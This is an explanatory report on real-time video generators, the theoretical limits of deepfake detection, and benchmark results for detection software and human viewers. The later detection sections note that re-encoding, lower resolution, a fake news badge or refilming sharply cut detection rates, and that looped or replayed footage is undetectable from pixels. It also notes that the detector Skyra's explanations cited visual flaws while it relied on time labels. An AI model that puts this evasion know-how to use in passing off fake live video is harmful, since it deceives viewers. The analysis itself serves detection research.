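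A generated person's appearance can drift within a minute. Zhu and colleagues tested two earlier real-time systems with an automatic score, out of 100, for whether the person on screen remains the same person. OmniForcing's score fell from 98.5 on five-second clips to 50.2 on one-minute videos, and Hallo-Live's fell from 97.4 to 67.6. Omni-LiveAvatar's fell only from 100 to 98.6.

One remedy is to keep a permanent reference. Omni-LiveAvatar uses the stored first second for this, and removing it worsened both picture quality and lip synchronisation. Another remedy is to delay finalising each block. *AvatarForcing* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a short queue of blocks, nearly finished at the front and mostly noise at the back. Each pass improves the whole queue and releases the front block, so the program revises each block several times with a rough preview of what follows. The researchers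 found that, for the same amount of computation, a longer queue often helped more than extra passes. However, the program needs a little of the coming speech before it can draw the lips.

Researchers can also train the model to recover from errors. In *Avatar-Forever*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) damage an early block, for example with blur or added noise, and have the model generate four more blocks from it, so the error spreads as it would during a real stream. They then train the model to produce the correct next block. Compared with distillation alone, this cut a standard measure of the statistical distance between generated and real video by 16.5%.

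None of these methods removes drift altogether. *Alaya-EVOKE* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes degradation drift, such as fading colours and blurred textures, from content drift, in which objects or the layout of a scene slowly change. Content drift is especially hard to see because any few seconds of the video can look fine, and a viewer has to compare moments far apart to notice, for example, that a building has gained a window.

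### Generated people

The table compares three systems from 2026 that generate a talking person and their surroundings. The H100 is another Nvidia data-centre chip.

| System | Reported by | Hardware | Picture size | Frames per second | Milliseconds per frame | Longest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-LiveAvatar | Zhu and colleagues | One H200 | 512 × 768 | 19.6 on 5-second clips, 22.0 on one-minute videos | 51 and 45 | 1 minute |
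| Avatar-Forever | Li, Ma and colleagues | One H100 | 768 × 512 | 27.2 | 37 | 11 min 44 s |
| InteractiveAvatar | Song, He and colleagues (2026), in *InteractiveAvatar* | H100s, with the generator and decoder on separate chips | 1024 × 576 | 26.7 | 37 | Not stated |

Omni-LiveAvatar, which also generates the voice, misses the 40-millisecond budget, but it could supply a stream at a lower frame rate. Avatar-Forever meets the budget only by reusing some earlier calculations. This shortcut cuts the time to make a 30-second video from 38.9 seconds to 26.7, and it lowers quality only slightly. When twenty people rated 30-second videos, the average score was 74.8 out of 100 with the shortcut and 76.0 without it, compared with 60.2 for the best rival. The ratings cover picture quality, movement and how well the sound fits, but they don't measure whether anyone would mistake the speaker for a real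 person.

The Avatar-Forever run of nearly 12 minutes is the most relevant result for fake streams, because many real video calls are no longer than that. Sampled frames show the same face and room throughout. But this is a single example that the researchers chose, and their systematic tests lasted 30 seconds. Cui and colleagues tested AvatarForcing more broadly, on 400 videos that averaged two minutes. It takes 34 milliseconds per frame.

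InteractiveAvatar comes closest to holding a conversation. It transcribes what the user says, and a language model generates a reply and selects an action, such as looking at a watch. The first frame of the response arrives after about 2.6 seconds. The language model's spoken reply takes 1.6 seconds of this, the video generator takes 0.45, the decoder takes 0.05, and other work takes the rest. If a human impostor supplied the voice, most of the delay would presumably disappear. Song and colleagues also report that objects may gradually vanish, and that quality can fall when the person moves far from the position in the reference picture.

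The failure rate over longer runs is still substantial. *Few-Step Streaming Video Generation via Condition Shifting* (2026) describes a test of 70 three-minute videos from each of two streaming models. For each model, raters judged 62 of the 70 usable, so roughly one video in nine failed. A usable video needed an average rating above 2 for following instructions and for matching sound to picture, which was a low threshold given that the models' overall averages were about 4.

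### Generated places

For faking a live view of a place, such as a harbour webcam, the nearest systems are interactive world models, which generate a scene that a user can move through, as in a video game but without a game engine. The best known, Google DeepMind's Genie 3, runs at 24 frames a second in 720p, a common high-definition format, and keeps a scene consistent for minutes (NeurIPS, *Keynote #9 Genie 3*). It generates one frame at a time, drawing on up to a minute of earlier detail (The Decoder, *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent*). Google opened a prototype to its top-tier US subscribers in January 2026 (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, *Project Genie*, 2026).

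Matrix-Game 3.5 can generate about a minute of 720p video at up to 20 frames a second on a single GPU, the type of chip that runs these models. The program estimates how far away each small patch of the picture is and stores the patch at that position in a three-dimensional map (Qian, Wang and colleagues, *Matrix-Game 3.5*, 2026). When the view returns to the same spot, the program retrieves the patches that should be visible and uses them to guide the new frame. It handles people and other moving things separately. *L3G-World* (2026) also builds a three-dimensional record, which grows with the area explored rather than the length of the stream, but it produces only 9 frames a second.

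How long a scene stays consistent depends heavily on the test. In *WorldFoundry* (2026), four of five systems looked coherent over 30-second runs, while an older version of Matrix-Game drifted. But moving steadily forward is an easy test because the model never has to show the same thing twice, so leaving a place and coming back reveals more.

Alaya-EVOKE has by far the longest runs, with seven two-hour videos and eight measured sessions of 65.5 minutes. In each measured session, brightness and colour changed somewhat at the start, then stayed nearly level. But it isn't quite real-time, because denoising alone takes 2.11 seconds for every 1.5 seconds of video on one H200 GPU, at only 384 × 640.

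It also keeps only the last 90 seconds of scene geometry. When the camera returned to a view within that time, the new picture typically differed from the old one by 13% to 17% of the full brightness range (a signal-to-noise ratio of 15.4 to 17.8 decibels). Yin and colleagues describe the result as recognisable but not pixel-accurate. They present the long sessions as evidence against runaway decay, but do not claim that a scene keeps its identity permanently.

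### From a demonstration to a street camera

These demonstrations show that one or two data-centre chips can generate a plausible person in real time for minutes, and that a gaming card can swap a face. The developers chose the conditions, such as the reference picture and the length of the run. The pictures are also small. A full high-definition frame has about five times as many pixels as one from Avatar-Forever, although that matters less for a feed meant to look like it comes from a cheap camera.

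Generating a street camera feed that stayed convincing for days would be much harder. Three days is about 370 times as long as the Avatar-Forever example and 36 times as long as Alaya-EVOKE's two-hour runs. A fixed viewpoint would help, as it does in short fake security clips, but it would also let viewers compare today's shopfront with yesterday's screenshot, which would reveal even slight content drift.

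On a generated street, shadows would also have to move with the sun, and a parked car would still have to be there after a bus passed in front of it. Yin and colleagues list moving objects and lasting changes in their state as unsolved problems for their own system. Restarting the generator from its first picture would clear the accumulated drift, but cars and pedestrians would suddenly jump or vanish. A generated street camera may still be possible, and progress has been fast, but no result described here comes close to testing one.

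A faker who doesn't need the feed to respond can prepare the video in advance, which removes the 40-millisecond limit and leaves time to discard bad clips. At LTX-2's 0.60 frames a second, one H200 could produce ten minutes of footage, as a series of short clips, in about seven hours. The faker could loop that footage indefinitely without drift, or loop genuine footage and not use a generator at all.

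## What theory says about the limits of detection

The generators in the last section still make mistakes, but a generator can defeat detection software if its videos could also have come from a real camera. In 2023 two groups of researchers disagreed about how far a similar overlap between AI-written and human-written text limits detection, and most of their argument also applies to video.

### The best any detector can do

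A passive detector is software that estimates, from the recording alone, whether a video came from real cameras or from a generator. Each source has a probability distribution, which gives how likely it is to produce each possible video. In *Limits of Deepfake Detection*, Agarwal and Varshney (2019) framed the detection of AI-made images as a choice between two such distributions.

Total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart the distributions of generated and real videos are. Any property a video can have, however complicated, may be more common in one source than in the other, and TV is the largest such difference in frequency. It is 0 if the two sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same video. If 30% of generated clips and 10% of real clips flicker, and the sources are otherwise identical, the TV is 0.2.

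"This detector flags it" is also a property of a video, so the difference between the detection rate and the false-positive rate can't exceed TV:

detection rate ≤ false-positive rate + TV

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned this into a limit on the AUC. The "curve" in "area under the curve" plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. The inequality puts a triangle in the top left corner of the plot out of reach. Two of its sides have length 1 − TV, so its area is (1 − TV)²/2. Subtracting that from the whole square gives

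AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

With a total variation distance (TV) of 0.2, the AUC is at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. At a false-positive rate of 1%, no detector can catch more than 21% of the fakes. Catching 90% of them at that rate would require a TV of at least 0.89.

Even the best detector may not reach the limit. In the flicker example, its AUC is only 0.60 because it can't rank clips within the flickering group or within the steady group. It would reach 0.68 if a fifth of generated clips had a flaw that real clips never have, a fifth of real clips had a detail that the generator never produces, and the rest were indistinguishable.

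### What carries over from text to video

The proof uses nothing specific to text, and Sadasivan and colleagues point out that it holds for any two distributions. But their evidence that TV shrinks as models improve comes only from toy data and four sizes of GPT-2, an early language model. Even for GPT-2, they had to sort the vocabulary into five groups because there were too many possible texts to handle. There are far more possible videos, so nobody can calculate TV for video directly.

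Hasan, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection*, found that many leading detectors did markedly worse on fakes from modern generators. A shrinking total variation distance between real and fake footage would explain the drop, but so would detectors having learned patterns specific to older generators when newer ones leave different patterns.

A detector's accuracy sets a minimum for the total variation distance (TV) between real and generated clips. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, gives the rule: if a classifier is right a share *a* of the time on equal numbers of each kind, TV is at least 2*a* − 1. Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Detect Early, Escalate Rarely*, measured a balanced accuracy of 0.82 for the detector VideoVeritas on clips from one benchmark, so the TV between the real and generated clips there was at least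 about 0.64. Poor accuracy doesn't show that TV is small, because if every known detector fails on some newer generator, the clues may be missing or may just not have been found yet.

Re-encoding real and generated videos with the same compression can't increase the total variation distance between their distributions and will usually reduce it, making them harder to tell apart.

*Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025) applies the same limit to images and argues that detection is always possible because some gap between the distributions always remains. The paper assumes this gap, which can be too small for reliable detection. For example, a total variation distance (TV) of 0.02 limits the AUC to about 0.52, where 0.5 is chance.

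Another objection is that generators use pseudorandom numbers, which a program calculates from a starting value called a seed. A generator can therefore produce only a limited set of outputs, and footage from real cameras would almost never match one, so the true total variation (TV) distance is close to 1. Sadasivan and colleagues accept this but reply that no practical detector could exploit it without knowing the seed, which a faker can randomise. Their reply should hold for video generators that start from pseudorandom noise.

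The limit is also too generous to detectors, because both 2023 papers treat human writing as a single known distribution. As Garland notes, an examiner faces many students with different styles. Cameras vary too. Suppose footage from cheap webcams at night has a TV of only 0.05 from a generator's output, and a platform requires a false-positive rate of at most 1% for every type of camera. Its detector can then catch at most 6% of that generator's fakes. A detector that caught 80% of them would have to flag at least 75% of the genuine night webcams, however well it did on studio footage.

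### Watching for longer

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) responded to the original result in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* by arguing that a detector often has more than one sample. For example, someone who suspects a social media account is a bot can read hundreds of its posts. In the flicker example, a single clip is weak evidence. But 100 independent clips would include about 10 that flicker if the source is real and about 30 if it is generated, so a cut-off at 20 would rarely give the wrong answer.

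As long as TV is above zero, enough independent samples will separate any two distributions. According to Chakraborty and colleagues, the number needed to reach an AUC of A is about

n = ln(2 / (1 − A)) / TV²

where ln is the natural logarithm. For an AUC of 0.99 and a TV of 0.2, this gives 5.3 / 0.04, or about 130 samples. The formula assumes that the best detector reaches the AUC limit exactly. Without that assumption, their method still guarantees success with about 230. Halving the TV quadruples the number.

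A video at 25 frames a second shows 130 frames in about five seconds, but these are far from 130 independent samples. A frame filmed 40 milliseconds after another shows the same wall in the same light through the same lens, so it adds very little information. Generated frames also depend on each other, because a streaming generator builds each block of video from earlier ones.

Agarwal and Varshney treated the pixels of an image as independent, and said that this made the test easier than it is for realistic images. The assumption can be badly misleading. With a million pixels and a total variation distance of just 0.01 per pixel, their formula gives a chance of error below one in a billion billion, far lower than any real detector achieves.

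Sadasivan and colleagues made the same objection about text, where sentences in a document are often correlated. Chakraborty and colleagues do have a second theorem for dependent samples, which requires more of them as the dependence gets stronger. A standard statistical formula gives a feel for the numbers. Suppose a detector's scores for neighbouring frames have a correlation of 0.999, which fades steadily as the frames get further apart. An hour of video has 90,000 frames, but for estimating the average score they are worth only

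90,000 × (1 − 0.999) / (1 + 0.999) ≈ 45

independent frames. Getting the equivalent of 130 would take nearly three hours. The correlation here is invented, and a busy street would presumably give new information faster than an empty car park.

Some clues also stay the same however long the stream runs. If a real camera has an odd lens that makes its pictures look artificial, they will look just as artificial after ten hours. The extra hours only add samples from that one camera, but the detector needs data on how cameras in general behave.

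Still, long observation has two advantages that the formula leaves out. A generated scene may drift, so its later hours can be easier to detect than its first minute. A looped recording eventually repeats, and a real outdoor camera practically never produces the same few minutes twice, so watching for longer than the loop lasts can expose a fake feed even if it contains no synthetic images.

A detector that checks a stream repeatedly also has to limit the build-up of false alarms. If it checks every minute with a 1% false-positive rate, and the results are independent, it will flag 1 − 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 45% of genuine streams within an hour. Cakiroglu and colleagues tested a detector that scores video as it arrives and keeps the highest score so far. They avoided the build-up by setting one threshold for the whole clip. This kept the false-positive rate at 3.9% against a target of 5%, although it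 rose to 6.8% on a different set of videos.

When the real and generated clips were equally long, their detector's AUC stayed at 0.68 from the first fraction of a second to the end, so watching longer didn't help. This was probably partly because the detector kept only the highest score, which lets one odd moment outweigh the rest of the clip. Averaging the same scores worked much better in their comparison of scoring rules, with an AUC of 0.885. Because the experiment used clips, it doesn't show how much a detector would gain from watching a feed for hours.

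### What a flag is worth

The earlier example used an invented detector, but a real detector's flags can also be mostly wrong. *Reality Perception Gap* (Liu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) found that the best of 18 detectors caught 14% of fakes at a 1% false-positive rate. Suppose a platform runs that detector on 10,000 streams, of which 1 in 100 is fake. The detector would catch 14 of the 100 fakes and wrongly flag 99 of the 9,900 real streams, so only 14 of its 113 flags, or about 1 in 8, would be correct.

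If 1 stream in 10 is fake, the same detector catches 140 fakes and wrongly flags 90 real streams, so 61% of its flags are correct. The table shows the same calculation for other detectors. *Latent Advection Deficit* (2026) describes one that wrongly flagged 26% of real clips when set to catch 90% of fakes. The detectors in the last two rows are hypothetical.

| Detector | Fakes caught | Real streams flagged | Correct flags if 1 in 100 is fake | Correct flags if 1 in 10 is fake |
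|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Latent Advection Deficit* | 90% | 26% | 3% | 28% |
| Best in *Reality Perception Gap* | 14% | 1% | 12% | 61% |
| Theoretical limit for a TV of 0.2 | 21% | 1% | 18% | 70% |
| Much better detector | 90% | 1% | 48% | 91% |
| Far better still | 99% | 0.1% | 91% | 99% |

A flag multiplies the odds that a stream is fake by the ratio of the detection rate to the false-positive rate. This ratio is 14 for the detector that catches 14% of fakes, but only about 3.5 for the one that catches 90%.

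A viewer can learn very little from the absence of a flag. In the first example, 86 fakes remain among the 9,887 streams that the detector passes, so passing lowers a stream's chance of being fake only from 1% to 0.87%.

The share of fakes surely differs by type of stream. A stream in which a supposed celebrity promises to double people's cryptocurrency is much more likely to be fake than a random harbour webcam, so it is more worth checking and a flag on it deserves more trust.

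### What the picture cannot show

Better detection of synthetic video doesn't help when the fake is a real recording passed off as live. Suppose a webcam streams a harbour live on Monday, and its owner streams exactly the same video on Tuesday, still labelled "live". Software that looks only at the pixels must give the same answer on both days, so it is wrong on one of them.

The total variation distance between honest video and replayed honest video is zero, so the best possible AUC is 0.5. Chakraborty and colleagues' reply doesn't change this, because no number of samples can separate two identical distributions. In practice a replay may have extra compression or a visible join where it loops, but a careful faker can avoid both.

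The same reasoning applies to footage of a mislabelled street or a staged scene. Actors may give themselves away by acting badly, but good actors may not, and the pixels don't show whether someone crying has really lost their home.

Facts from outside the video can separate the distributions of real and fake feeds again. If it rained in the harbour all Tuesday, real video from Tuesday shows wet ground, and a sunny recording from Monday no longer fits. The checker now knows more about what a real feed should look like, even though the pixels haven't changed.

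### Why an unpredictable event helps

A faker who knows the forecast can choose a recording with the right weather, but can't choose one that contains the answer to a question nobody has asked yet.

Suppose a checker picks a random six-digit number and asks the person on camera to write it down and hold it up. An honest caller can always do this, but an old recording has only a one-in-a-million chance of showing the right number. The frequency of a match is therefore 1 for honest calls and 0.000001 for recordings, so the total variation distance (TV) between them is at least 0.999999. It may have been zero before the request.

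A request is easier to fake when it has few possible answers. If the checker asks for one to five raised fingers, a faker can film all five answers beforehand and play the right one. The request also has to be unpredictable to the faker, so a well-known "random" request that every bank uses doesn't work.

A correct answer also limits how old the video can be. If the answer appears four seconds after the question, the part of the picture showing it is at most four seconds old. The rest could be older, since a faker can place a live hand in front of a recorded room.

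A live generator can pass a test that asks the person on camera to write down a number, because it doesn't need to know the number in advance. In a face swap, the impostor writes the number, and the software keeps the hand and changes the face. Software that generates the whole person has to draw the right digits within the time allowed, which is harder but possible in principle. If the test is a head turn or a hand across the face, the checker again has to tell a generated picture from a real one. An actor can pass any of these tests without software.

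## Tests of detection software and human viewers

The limits in the last section apply to the best possible detector. Researchers have tested several dozen actual detectors, and some of these studies also tested people. Many detectors were almost perfect in early tests but did little better than guessing on clips from newer generators. Some recent detectors still do well on fresh files, but the best of them loses most of its ability once people have reposted a video a few times.

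### Four kinds of trace

In *Reality Perception Gap*, Liu and colleagues sort passive detectors into four families according to the trace they look for.

Frequency and noise detectors examine the finest detail in a picture. Generators remove noise step by step and usually enlarge a smaller version of the picture at the end, and both operations leave regular patterns. Cameras leave different patterns, such as sensor grain. Software can separate a frame into low frequencies (broad areas of light and dark) and high frequencies (fine texture), then look for patterns too faint for people to see. WaveRep, the best detector of this type in Liu and colleagues' tests, relies mainly on diagonal patterns in the middle and upper frequencies, which survive a single compression better than horizontal or vertical ones.

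Feature detectors start from a large image model, such as CLIP, already trained on a huge collection of ordinary pictures. The model turns a frame into a list of numbers, called features, that describe its content and style. Developers then train a small classifier to separate the features of real frames from those of generated ones. GenD and UnivFD work this way and score each frame separately, so they can't detect that an object has changed shape between frames.

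Motion detectors compare frames with each other. Some use a network trained on examples of real and generated movement, while others, such as D3, apply a fixed formula.

Vision-language detectors are AI models that take in pictures and answer questions in words. Most explain their verdicts, but the explanations can be poor. Tan, Lan and colleagues (2026) found in *VideoVeritas* that BusterX++, which learned from rewards for correct verdicts, relied on broad impressions such as lighting and surroundings. Skyra, which learned from about 4,000 hand-annotated examples, searched for flaws mechanically and could miss a parody that plainly contradicted known facts.

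Tan and colleagues first trained their own detector, also called VideoVeritas, to track small objects and count shapes that they had added to videos. Cakiroglu and colleagues, whose work the last section described, measured VideoVeritas's balanced accuracy at 0.82. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of fakes flagged and the share of real videos not flagged, so guessing gives 0.5. On Liu and colleagues' clips, VideoVeritas flagged 27% of the fakes and 18% of the real videos, for a balanced accuracy of only 0.55.

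### D3, step by step

D3, short for "detection by difference of differences", borrows the distinction between speed and acceleration from mechanics. Its developers, Zheng, Suo and colleagues (2025), found in *D3* that the speed of change fluctuates a lot in real videos but tends to be too even in generated ones.

D3 takes up to two seconds of video at eight frames a second. A ready-made image model turns each frame into a list of features, and D3 measures the distance between the lists for neighbouring frames. With T frames spaced Δt apart, it calculates

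F₁(k) = distance between frames k and k + 1, divided by Δt

F₂(k) = (F₁(k) − F₁(k − 1)) / Δt

F₁ is the speed of change and F₂ is its acceleration. The final score is the standard deviation of F₂, which measures how widely the accelerations vary:

score = √[ sum of (F₂(k) − average F₂)² / (T − 3) ]

A low score is suspicious. Take two invented clips of six frames each, with Δt set to 1 to keep the numbers simple:

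| Clip | Distances between frames (F₁) | Changes in distance (F₂) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, from a handheld camera | 4, 7, 3, 7, 4 | +3, −4, +4, −3 | 4.1 |
| Generated | 5, 5.5, 5, 4.5, 5 | +0.5, −0.5, −0.5, +0.5 | 0.6 |

For the real clip, the squares of the changes add up to 50. Dividing by 3 and taking the square root gives 4.1. The distances in each clip add up to 25, so a detector that measured only the amount of change could not tell the clips apart. D3 would flag the generated clip at any threshold between 0.6 and 4.1.

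D3 needs no examples of fakes to learn from, and it can check 1,000 clips in under a minute on one gaming graphics card. On GenVideo, a collection of fakes from ten generators, it had an average AUC of 0.977. It did badly on videos from Text2Video-Zero, a generator in another collection, because their frames fit together so poorly that, by D3's measure, the videos fluctuated like real ones.

The formula also suggests that D3 might well classify real webcam footage as generated, because a fixed camera above an empty car park produces small, steady distances between frames.

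### Why early scores were so high

According to Liu and colleagues, detectors trained on older collections of clips score above 97% on them. This is partly because a detector can learn traits specific to one generator. Ma, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection*, tested 33 detectors on AIGVDBench, a collection of over 440,000 videos that includes the output of 31 generators. They trained 22 of the detectors on fakes from a single generator, Open-Sora. On new Open-Sora clips, 20 of the 22 had an AUC above 0.99. One of these, MViTv2, had a perfect score on those clips but scored 0.49, no better than guessing, on clips from another generator, Wan 2.1.

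D3 was not trained on fakes, so such training can't explain its success on GenVideo. The age of the generators is a likelier reason, since Tan and colleagues say outdated models made most of the videos in GenVideo. When Liu and colleagues ran D3 on AIGVDBench, its AUC was only about 0.69, even without simulated reposting.

Detectors can also learn accidental differences between the real and fake files in a collection. If all the real videos use one compression format and all the fakes use another, a detector can score perfectly without learning anything about generated pictures. Ma and colleagues therefore converted every video to the same format, H.264. Differences in frame rate, resolution and length can cause the same problem.

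*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that Skyra relied on one of these shortcuts. Skyra receives 16 frames from a clip, each with a time label. One version flagged 34% of the clips of varying lengths made by the generator Wan2.2. When the researchers had Wan2.2 remake the clips from the same pictures and descriptions, but all about five seconds long, Skyra flagged 96%.

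Liang and colleagues tested whether the pictures or the time labels caused the difference by replacing the times with frame numbers and leaving the pictures unchanged. Across eight generators, Skyra had flagged clips that ended at exactly five seconds an average of 48.6 percentage points more often than other clips. With frame numbers, the gap shrank to 1.5 points and Skyra's balanced accuracy fell from 0.69 to 0.54. In Skyra's training data, ending at exactly five seconds had been a clue to whether a clip was fake. Skyra's explanations had described visual flaws even though it relied heavily on the time labels.

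### Newer generators

Liang and colleagues built a harder collection, RA-Bench, from 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters, accidents and other public events. They gave nine generators the first frame of each clip and a written description of what followed. Some companies' filters blocked some of the requests, which left 16,056 fakes, or 17,886 videos including the real clips. Each fake starts with the same scene as a real clip and uses the same compression format, so a detector can't tell them apart by subject or format.

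The researchers first tested seven detectors that don't use language models. In earlier tests, these had AUCs from 0.68 to 0.99. On RA-Bench, their average AUC ranged from 0.44 to 0.57, depending on the generator. When allowed to flag 5% of real clips, the detectors caught on average between 3% and 8% of the fakes.

In 26 of the 63 combinations of detector and generator, the AUC was below 0.5, which means that the detector tended to score real clips as more likely to be fake than generated ones. Scores with an AUC far below 0.5 still contain information, because reversing them would separate the two groups well. On a separate set of clips that Wan2.2 made from text alone, CNNSpot had an AUC of 0.16, which would have become 0.84 if its verdicts were reversed. But a user who doesn't know which generator made a video can't know when to reverse them.

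General-purpose AI models also had trouble. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with an average balanced accuracy of 0.63, but its results ranged from 0.54 on the generator Seedance 2.0 to 0.75 on LTX. GPT-5.5 flagged only 3% to 4% of the fakes. When the researchers asked it for a suspicion rating as well as a verdict, the ratings separated real videos from fakes somewhat better than chance (AUC 0.62), so its threshold for calling a video fake was far too high. A small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, flagged 20% of fakes with one wording of the question and 98% with another. Newer models may do better.

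Liu and colleagues built Reality Perception Gap (RPG), a collection of 10,000 clips, about 70% of them fake. Over half of the source videos are surveillance footage or show crime, disasters or war. The researchers made most of the fakes by generating a video from a real clip's first frame, and others by replacing a person in a real clip, changing its lighting or generating a continuation. To add realistic damage, they then put every clip through between 1 and 20 simulated uploads, with compression settings based on real uploads to six platforms, including TikTok and WhatsApp.

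Liu and colleagues also tried to remove shortcuts by matching the lengths of real and fake clips, deleting information from the files and changing the playback speed of 40% of the clips. They keep the answers on a server so that developers can't train on them.

The table shows the best-known results from each family. "Own threshold" is the setting that the developers chose.

| Detector | Family | AUC | Fakes caught at a 1% false-positive rate | Fakes caught at own threshold | Real clips flagged at own threshold |
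|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaveRep | Frequency | 0.64 | 14.1% | 11.9% | 0.5% |
| GenD | Features | 0.57 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| D3 | Motion | 0.69 | 1.3% | 73.9% | 43.9% |
| Ivy-xDetector | Vision-language | 0.65 | 3.0% | 13.8% | 5.4% |
| Skyra-RL | Vision-language | 0.60 | 11.4% | 27.5% | 2.5% |

WaveRep caught 14.1% of fakes at a 1% false-positive rate, the best result of all 18 detectors. D3 had the highest AUC but caught hardly any fakes at that setting, because it rated some real clips at least as suspicious as almost every fake. WaveRep was worse at separating real clips from fakes overall, but it correctly gave a small group of fakes very suspicious scores. A platform that needs to keep false alarms rare would therefore choose WaveRep over D3, despite WaveRep's lower AUC.

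An open contest produced much better results. *Advancing Reliable Synthetic Video Detection* (Trapeznikov, Mancino-Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes the SAFE Challenge, in which 12 teams submitted detectors to run on hidden clips. The full data set had 6,000 clips, including output from 13 generators and real footage from 21 sources, such as phones, drones and wildlife cameras. On clips the organisers had not altered, the winning University of Naples team's detector had an AUC of 0.93. It caught 84% of fakes and wrongly flagged 12% of real clips as fake.

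These results are more consistent than they look. WaveRep also had an AUC of 0.93 on the RPG clips before the simulated uploads. It was not among the seven detectors that did so badly on RA-Bench, several of which were years older. Recent generators evidently still leave traces in a fresh file, and a good recent detector can find many of them. But none of the SAFE detectors worked well enough to be useful at false-positive rates below 1%.

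### What reposting removes

Liu and colleagues isolated the effect of reposting by running the same detectors on the same clips before and after re-encoding. WaveRep's AUC fell from 0.93 to nearly 0.5 within five re-encodings, because it depends on the fine detail that compression discards. After 20 re-encodings, the noise in a real frame and in its generated counterpart looked nearly the same, since both mainly showed the outlines of large objects and the blocks that compression had created.

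Detectors that use larger features of the picture lost less accuracy when clips were reposted. GenD's AUC fell by 0.08 and Skyra-RL's by 0.06, while D3's stayed near 0.69. But these detectors started out less accurate, and none of the four was both accurate on fresh clips and resistant to reposting.

The SAFE organisers applied 14 changes to clips, one at a time, most of them too mild to notice. On unaltered clips, the top five teams had an average AUC of 0.88. This fell to 0.77 after a single H.264 compression, 0.74 after blurring and 0.72 after noise was added. Playing a clip on a screen and filming it with a webcam lowered the average to 0.62.

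At the thresholds the teams had chosen, refilming made more real clips look fake, although Trapeznikov and colleagues had expected it to make fakes look real. A detector might therefore flag a video because it was refilmed, even if the footage is real. That flag could still be a useful warning about a supposed live stream, since a host who films another screen is usually not showing what viewers think they are seeing.

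To imitate sharing, Liang and colleagues changed RA-Bench clips in four ways: converting them through two compression formats, halving their height and width, reducing them to eight frames a second, and adding a made-up news badge. The table shows average results for BusterX++ and two versions of Skyra, which they ran both with time labels and with frame numbers.

| Changes to the clips | Fakes flagged |
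|---|---|
| None | 46.0% |
| Re-encoding | 29.9% |
| Re-encoding and news badge | 14.0% |
| Re-encoding and lower resolution | 7.9% |
| All four changes | 1.4% |

After all four changes, the Skyra versions flagged 1.2% to 2.4% of fakes but 2.7% to 16% of real clips, so a flag had become weak evidence that a video was real.

The news badge is the most worrying change because anyone can add one for free, and it halved the detection rate without altering the event shown. These detectors apparently learned to associate a broadcaster's logo with genuine footage.

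### Real cameras that look fake

Detectors can mistake the faults of ordinary cameras for signs of AI. A lens may drift in and out of focus, and dim light makes the picture grainy. Many sensors record a frame line by line, so fast-moving objects lean to one side (rolling shutter). Liu and colleagues tested detectors on real clips with these faults and on ordinary real clips. The false-positive rate on the clips with faults was 39 percentage points higher for the detector D3 and about 20 points higher for two others, SPLIT and VideoFACT.

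The result for D3 is odd, because a lens that keeps refocusing should make the picture fluctuate more, and D3 treats fluctuation as a sign of a real camera. Perhaps blur and grain hide so much detail that the image model rates neighbouring frames as more alike. A cheap outdoor webcam at night is likely to have several of these faults at once.

Poor footage doesn't always make fakes harder to detect. In the SAFE Challenge, the top teams separated wildlife-camera clips from fakes with an average AUC of 0.97, the best result for any source. Their average for dashboard cameras was 0.78, and one team that did well overall scored only 0.49 on them, about the same as guessing. A good average across many kinds of video can therefore hide failure on one kind of camera.

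Fakes can also be harder to detect when they imitate rough footage. Liu and colleagues found that Ivy-xDetector's detection rate was about two-thirds lower on fake surveillance, war, crime and disaster clips than on other fakes. Skyra-RL's was 13 percentage points lower. Both models rely partly on whether a scene makes sense, and real footage of such events is often blurred and chaotic too. Like viewers of fake security-camera clips, these detectors seem to treat poor quality as normal in such footage.

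### What people notice

Liu and colleagues also showed 22 clips, 12 fake and 10 real, to 212 undergraduates and 13 AI specialists. The specialists judged 52% of the clips correctly and the undergraduates 55%, which is also the score for calling every clip fake.

Undergraduates recognised 46% of the fakes but called about 34% of the real clips fake. The specialists recognised 33% of the fakes and called about 25% of the real clips fake, so they were more reluctant to call anything fake but no better at telling the difference. These specialists were graduate students and industry researchers who knew how AI works. Professional video examiners, who are trained to examine footage, might have done better. The test used only 22 clips, so a few unusually hard ones could also have changed the result.

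RA-Bench has a much larger sample. Twenty reviewers watched clips in random order and called each one real, generated or uncertain. Three reviewers judged each clip. The reviewers recognised 68.6% of the fakes from open-source generators, which anyone can download and run, but only 52.9% of those from closed ones, which companies keep on their own servers. All 20 reviewers did better on the open-source fakes. Among the closed generators, they recognised 45.1% of clips from Kling and 40.7% from Seedance 2.0.

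Reviewers also mistook real clips for AI-generated ones 22.8% of the time. They were less than twice as likely to label a Seedance 2.0 clip AI-generated as to label a real clip that way, so a viewer's suspicion is only weak evidence that a clip is fake.

If "uncertain" counts as a mistake, the RA-Bench reviewers' balanced accuracy was about 0.66, slightly higher than Gemini's 0.63. The undergraduates in Liu and colleagues' study scored about 0.56. One likely reason is that the RA-Bench reviewers saw cleaner clips. The RPG clips shown to the undergraduates had been compressed repeatedly, and the researchers had removed clues such as odd playback speeds.

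People and detection software tend to miss the same fakes. Liang and colleagues collected 633 fakes that five reviewers had all called real. Gemini flagged 34% of these, compared with 50% of fakes from the same mix of generators. A second check by a person would therefore catch fewer of the fakes that software misses than it would if their mistakes were independent.

### The usual visual clues

People often advise viewers to look for malformed hands, garbled lettering, overly smooth movement and low resolution. The benchmarks report results by generator and type of scene, so they give only indirect evidence about hands and lettering. The RA-Bench reviewers were free to look for both, but they still missed most of the clips from the two best generators. Any such mistakes in those clips were evidently too rare or small for most reviewers to notice in a few seconds of video.

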